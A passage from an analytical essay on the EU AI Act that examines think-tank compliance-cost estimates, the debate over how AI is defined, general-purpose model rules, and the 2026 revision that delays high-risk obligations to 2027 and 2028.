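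The number remained popular despite the dispute. In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the estimate of a 20% fall in investment. The article put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years, about half of the €31 billion in its headline.

### The small firm's €400,000

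The estimate for small businesses is easier to defend and does not depend on the 17% figure. Renda and colleagues interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, about what a company with 100 employees would pay to put one medical device on the EU market. If the company had no quality management system, setting one up and getting the product assessed would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. Adding a year's maintenance to the top of the range gives €401,450, evidently the source of the Center's "up to €400,000".

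That figure appears in the study, but it is the most expensive first-year case for a firm with 100 employees. The Center was writing about a small business with a turnover of €10 million, a category that Tech Monitor described as having up to 50 employees. For a firm of 50 with no existing system, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

The Center said the €400,000 would equal about 40% of the small firm's profits, which implies profits of €1 million. On the same assumption, the correct upper figure would be 32% of profits in the first year. Maintaining the system would then cost about 7% a year, if the firm launched nothing new. That is still a heavy burden for a company with a single AI product, but a company with several could spread much of the cost across them.

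The press release also described the typical affected firm as one that "deploys" high-risk AI. CEPS pointed out that only providers, the companies that supply such systems, had to have a quality management system. This requirement would not apply to a clinic that buys the scan reader.

Fees for outside audits and reviews make up more than a quarter of the €401,450, which gives some idea of what was at stake in the 2020 dispute over self-assessment. A firm allowed to check itself could save up to €114,000 in the first year, though it would spend some of that on its own checks.

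In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), Haataja and Bryson criticised Mueller for treating the impact assessment and the support study as one source. They pointed out that the Commission had used the study selectively, leaving some kinds of cost, including quality management systems, out of its own assessment. In a press article reproduced as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such systems, and that including the cost would be "misleading". By attributing the €400,000 to the impact assessment, Mueller made it look as though the Commission had accepted a cost that it had deliberately excluded.

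The Commission's reason for excluding the cost of a quality management system is not very good. Its official told Tech Monitor that companies that already had such a system would incur no additional costs, but Renda and colleagues had estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 to upgrade its system and get one product assessed. Mueller replied that the law would favour established companies if they had these systems and new ones did not. Mueller's argument seems right, as far as the study's evidence goes.

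 Renda and colleagues themselves warned that the upfront cost might be too high for smaller firms and could keep them out of the market.

In 2022, Pellegrino and colleagues modelled compliance costs for an AI provider with 150 employees and revenues of €23.2 million. When they applied the support study's percentages to the company's entire AI business, the cost came to almost €4 million, equivalent to the work of about 70 full-time employees. That is nearly half the company's staff, which is hard to believe. When they instead priced the software and activities the company would need, they got €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and €229,444 if publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities helped. They called this a first attempt that still needed empirical testing. Their result suggests that the Center's figure for a small firm was high but of the right order of magnitude, and that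 multiplying 17% by a whole market, as in the €31 billion estimate, can greatly overstate the cost.

### Products that never appear

Mueller's broader argument does not depend on any of these totals. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a Center report published that December, objected that the support study counted costs to existing businesses but ignored the companies and tools that the law would prevent from existing.

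The study gives this some support, since some of the companies its researchers interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI. Renda and colleagues noted that this would lower the total compliance cost, because a company that leaves the market has nothing to comply with. A low total could therefore mean either that the rules are cheap to follow or that they have driven companies away.

Nobody estimated the size of this loss or of the benefits. The Commission's official said that the Center had ignored the value of legal certainty and public trust, which could encourage companies to invest. Repeating the Center's argument from 2019, Mueller answered that there was "no evidence" that a lack of trust explained Europe's shortage of successful AI start-ups.

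### A spreadsheet that counts as AI

In *Feedback on the Artificial Intelligence Act proposed by the European Commission* (August 2021), Mueller agreed that AI should be subject to a "well-designed regulatory framework" with guardrails against potential harms. This was friendlier to regulation than the Center's June 2020 filing, which had favoured voluntary practices, but the change may be mostly one of tone. A few weeks earlier, Mueller had told Tech Monitor that there was "no urgent need to rush to regulate", and that legislators should act on evidence if existing laws turned out to be unsuitable for AI.

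In December, Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey, and Mueller turned to the proposal's definition of AI. Software would count as AI if its developers had used a technique on a list and it generated outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. The list included machine learning, but also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought this covered most software.

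Their simplest example is a school that writes a macro, a small program inside an Excel spreadsheet, to help with admissions. The macro looks up each applicant's postcode and reports whether the child lives in the catchment area. It follows a logical rule and its output influences a decision, so on their reading it is AI. It is also high-risk, because the school intends to use it to determine access to education, which is a listed use. The school would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment. If a secretary checked the same postcodes on a map, none of these duties would apply.

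This argument is much better than the €31 billion estimate. A court might have decided that a postcode lookup was too simple to count as AI, since the list's examples of logic-based methods included expert systems and inference engines, but a school could not have been sure beforehand. Simple software can still do harm, since an out-of-date list of postcodes could shut out children who are entitled to a place. Barczentewicz and Mueller suggested addressing such harm by regulating the decision, whatever tool people use to make it. A law against unfair hiring, for instance, would apply to employers whether or not they used AI.

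Some of their other examples are weaker. They claimed that a tool to help a bank's call-centre staff find a customer's files would be high-risk because it relates to financial services. Finding a file doesn't decide who gets a loan, and the example seems to repeat the mistake CEPS had criticised of confusing sectors with uses.

They also used the broad definition to defend the Center's cost estimate, arguing that critics who cited the 10% had not accounted for it. The broad definition does make the 10% less certain. But the €31 billion came from forecasts of spending on the AI market, which are unlikely to include a school's spreadsheets. If the law covered such things, their cost would be on top of the €31 billion, and nobody had estimated it.

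Barczentewicz and Mueller offered two ways to narrow the definition. The EU could limit it to machine-learning systems whose outputs humans cannot understand or trace. This would exclude the school's macro and probably still cover the scan reader, though they admitted it would penalise systems that are accurate but hard to explain. Or the EU could define AI by what it can do, for example as a system that autonomously makes decisions affecting "the physical welfare of its users". That wording would exclude the program that rejects applicants for nursing jobs, because losing a job opportunity is not a physical harm and the applicants are not the program's users. Yet elsewhere in the report they included judging job applications among the things a narrower law should cover.

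## What became of the arguments as the AI Act was adopted and revised (2022 to 2026)

After the dispute over its €31 billion estimate, the Center turned to which software the law should cover. In December 2022 it published an article by Koen Holtman and Patrick Grady, who argued that the duties for high-risk systems would unintentionally apply to smartphones and other connected devices. Grady, a policy analyst at the Center, made a broader argument two months later in ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023).

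Technology neutrality is the idea that laws should not favour or penalise particular technologies. Grady thought the proposed Act violated it by covering a great deal of software that posed no new risk. He wanted to limit the law to machine-learning systems whose workings people cannot interpret.

Grady held that neutrality allows special rules for special risks. This makes it consistent to demand neutrality and still single out one technology, but the case for doing so depends on whether opacity is the only new risk. Suppose a hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs with a simple formula that deducts points for years out of work. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it will disadvantage many mothers, so Grady's version of the Act would not apply. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, and she might never see the formula.

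### General-purpose AI and the December 2023 deal

Chatbots made neutrality harder to maintain. The think tank CERRE (2025) explains that the Commission had built the Act around AI systems used in particular contexts, with the provider of each system mainly responsible for it. A large language model has no single context, since the same model can draft a poem or help rank nurses. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an account of a roundtable the Center organised, reports that the French delegation had introduced the term "general-purpose AI" into the negotiations. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added separate rules for such models.

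Outside experts were pressing for this, and Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, reported on one such appeal that April. The Cambridge-led researchers had already asked for rules on general-purpose components in their 2020 response to the White Paper. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examined nine documents on the issue and concluded that the rules for general-purpose models seemed to make the Act more future-proof, even though they departed from technology neutrality.

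Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, said in a statement that the EU should have paused until it better understood what it was regulating (ITIF, 2023). He thought poorly conceived laws were at least as likely as poorly conceived technology to have unintended consequences, and that "fixing technology is usually much easier than fixing bad laws".

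The EU had by then spent almost four years on the subject, so the charge of haste fits the late additions better than the Act as a whole. DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) supported regulating the uses of AI but objected to a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models". CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), from another technology trade association, complained that negotiators had sacrificed future-proof legislation for a quick deal. Both groups wanted a better law, while Castro doubted that the EU should be legislating yet.

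### The complaints and the adopted text

The EU's institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex. It entered into force that August, but most of its duties were due to start later. Several of its clauses at least partly address complaints from 2020 and 2021.

Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. The school's postcode macro, the simplest example Barczentewicz and Mueller had used against the original definition, should therefore fall outside the new one. But the EU didn't adopt their narrower definition, and some logic-based software still counts as AI, whether or not people can follow its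 reasoning. The new wording closely follows a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, so the OECD is a more obvious source than the Center's report. The boundary evidently still needed explaining, because the Commission later issued guidelines on what counts as AI.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list of high-risk uses from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that files job applications by date could qualify, but a program that ranks the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a narrower high-risk category in 2020, and Mueller had complained in 2021 that vague definitions would cover too much. The exemption's weakness is that the provider decides whether it applies. The provider must document its reasoning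 and register the system, so an authority can check the decision.

The 2021 proposal had required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no developer of a large system could honestly promise. Article 10 of the adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. Data must also be "sufficiently representative", a phrase for which the Cambridge-led researchers had requested a clear benchmark in 2020. The Act doesn't contain one. On training data, the new wording resolved much of Chivot's complaint about unrealistic requirements, but it also made the law less precise.

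The Commission gave way early on conformity assessments. Its April 2021 proposal let the makers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own systems, and Article 43 of the adopted Act keeps that arrangement. The company selling the nurse-ranking program, for example, does its own assessment. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Products such as the scan reader follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which for medical software often requires assessment by a notified body. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for self-assessment in 2020, while BEUC and the Cambridge-led researchers had opposed it. The Center's 2021 campaign can't have produced this change, because the Commission made it before the campaign began.

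Small firms got less at first. The Act gave them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. But only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use a simplified quality management system, so the small business in the Center's €400,000 example was too big to qualify.

### What the Center asked for in 2025

By June 2025 the Act was in force and the Commission was planning how to get more organisations to use AI. The Center for Data Innovation's unsigned *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union's Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is much friendlier than Chivot's filing five years earlier. It welcomes the Commission's ambition and makes four recommendations.

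The first is a public fund, AdoptAI, to help hospitals, schools, courts and other public bodies pilot and buy AI systems. The EU had just launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, some of it for very large computing centres. The Center thought public bodies also needed money to adopt AI, along with technical assistance and help with procurement and skills.

The Center next asked for simpler regulation for large businesses as well as small ones. It argued that small firms depend on tools built by large ones, so delays at large firms slow down small ones too. It wanted clear compliance guidance, less documentation and broad access to sandboxes. It didn't ask the EU to repeal the Act or postpone the high-risk rules, and it didn't mention the €31 billion figure.

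The argument about large firms is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Center cited press reports from April 2025 that Google had held back an AI feature in most member states and that Meta had excluded the EU from its Llama 4 multimodal models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems had not yet started at that date. Fear of future rules may have influenced the companies' decisions, but so may other laws, such as data protection law. ITIF's 2026 list of supporters included Google's parent company and Meta, both of which would gain if the EU extended simplification to large developers.

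The two remaining recommendations had little to do with the Act. The Center wanted publicly funded computing centres to employ technology transfer teams to find users for useful research that had no obvious business model. It also wanted the EU to promote AI first in sectors that already had shared European data spaces, and to let for-profit companies join data schemes for the public good that EU law reserved for non-profits. It cited Meta's free translation models, which cover 200 languages, as an example.

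### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package amending several digital laws. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the package that amends the AI Act, is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

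As of December 2026, the rules for listed uses, such as the nurse-ranking program, are due to apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as the scan reader, are due to apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are that standards were late and that national authorities and assessment systems were set up slowly, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, while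 the rest were still in development.

The delay supports the warning that ITIF's Nigel Cory gave in 2020 about missing standards and testing capacity. It gives less support to Chivot's preference for industry-led standards over legislation, because industry experts do much of the work in the standards bodies and were late even though a law depended on their standards.

Many organisations had asked for more time. CCIA Europe (2026) wanted "realistic implementation deadlines". DIGITALEUROPE (2026) urged lawmakers to pass a delay quickly and leave deeper reform for a separate review. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, said in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) that the Commission had included many of its proposals. The regulation mentions consultations with stakeholders without naming any. The Center had asked for simplification five months before the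 proposal, as had many others, and there is no sign that its submission made the difference.

Besides moving the dates, the regulation lets all small and medium-sized firms use the simplified quality management system. This addresses the best part of Mueller's 2021 case, which was the cost of a quality management system to a small company. The EU also extended some of the help to somewhat larger companies, but not to the large developers the Center had in mind.

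Other changes narrow what counts as a safety component. AI can no longer be classed as high-risk just because it is part of a regulated product, and a function that only adds convenience doesn't count as a safety component. This should ease Holtman and Grady's worry about smartphones. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where sectoral law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip duplicate requirements. That may help the scan reader's maker, which must also comply with medical device law.

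The revision loosened parts of the Act, but it also banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The EU acted much as the Center had recommended in 2020, by legislating once there was clear evidence of harm. The case also shows the drawback of waiting for such evidence, because people had already been abused before the EU acted.

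Castro's claim that bad laws are hard to fix looks a little weaker now, since the EU amended the Act about eight months after the Commission proposed changes. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic, arguing that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. More changes may follow, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the package as the first step before a wider review of EU digital law.

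### The case for keeping the rules

Opponents of the revision thought the EU was giving up protections before anyone had tried them. In an open letter, 127 civil society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. The package also weakened privacy law, so their description covers more than the AI Act.

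Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI system detects people and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the forklift doesn't stop. Without records, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's high-risk rules would have applied directly to such a system, but the revision removed machinery from those rules. The Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law.

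There is no formal gap, because the rules for other products start on the same date. The forklift's brake would still count as a safety component because it is meant to prevent injury. But the workers' protection now depends on the Commission finishing on time, and the standards bodies' record on deadlines is not encouraging. Ståhl and Romani add that manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections the law does not guarantee.

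The delay may also have effects long after it ends, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A nurse-ranking program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years. The researchers who answered the White Paper had opposed any exemption for existing systems, and the postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market.

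The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the procedure, noting that negotiations on the AI part were too far along for a proper impact assessment. The innovation principle implies that lawmakers should study the effects of weakening a rule as well as of adopting one.

### The argument moves to America and to open models

In September 2026 ITIF was still criticizing the Act, but now mainly for its effects on American companies. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026) argues that US firms will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. For example, US chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones get 0.03%. Nagrath fears that the costs will help China catch up.

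This mostly shows that American companies have a lot of European customers. A Chinese or French company selling the same product would have the same duties, and the US firms also collect the revenue. Nagrath's complaint about fines is stronger. The maximum is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, that would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year its AI business was then bringing in. But that maximum applies only to banned practices such as social scoring, and the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 3%. A fine based only on a giant company's AI revenue in Europe might also be too small to deter it.

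The Center's own writers were less combative. In *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026), Grady advised Europe to concentrate on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and not to count on building the most powerful closed ones. He partly blamed EU regulation for making it hard to reach the necessary scale. But he also reported that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States, and that US investors put about ten times as much venture capital into AI in 2025. With gaps that large, lighter rules alone would probably not have given Europe a leading closed model.

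The Center also returned to definitions in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), in which Michelle Lopes Maldonado warned that lawmakers who define "frontier models" too broadly will burden relatively harmless ones. This resembles the earlier concern about spreadsheets, but applies to much larger systems. The AI Act uses computing power to make this kind of distinction, imposing stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

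### What the figures can show so far

The Center forecast that costs of €31 billion would build up between 2021 and 2025, but the high-risk requirements behind that estimate did not apply at any time in that period. Although companies will have spent something on preparing, the forecast as published did not come true, regardless of whether its arithmetic was sound.

DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €3.3 billion a year, from the March 2026 article that still had the €31 billion in its headline, is an industry estimate. It is more than twice the €1.5 billion that the Commission's support study implies for 2025, including conformity assessments. Both figures are forecasts, since the high-risk rules still don't apply.

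Use of AI has meanwhile grown quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. These figures don't show whether the Act held back adoption. Eurostat counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that screens job applicants, though the high-risk rules will never affect the first. Better and cheaper tools could also have driven the growth even if fear of the coming rules held it back somewhat.

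A better test would compare adoption of hiring software, which the high-risk rules cover, with adoption of scheduling software, which they mostly don't, before and after December 2027 and both inside and outside the EU. If hiring software fell behind only in the EU and only after the rules began, that would be good evidence for the Center's prediction. Researchers would still have to allow for companies rushing out products early to avoid the requirements, which would raise adoption before the deadline and exaggerate the later drop.
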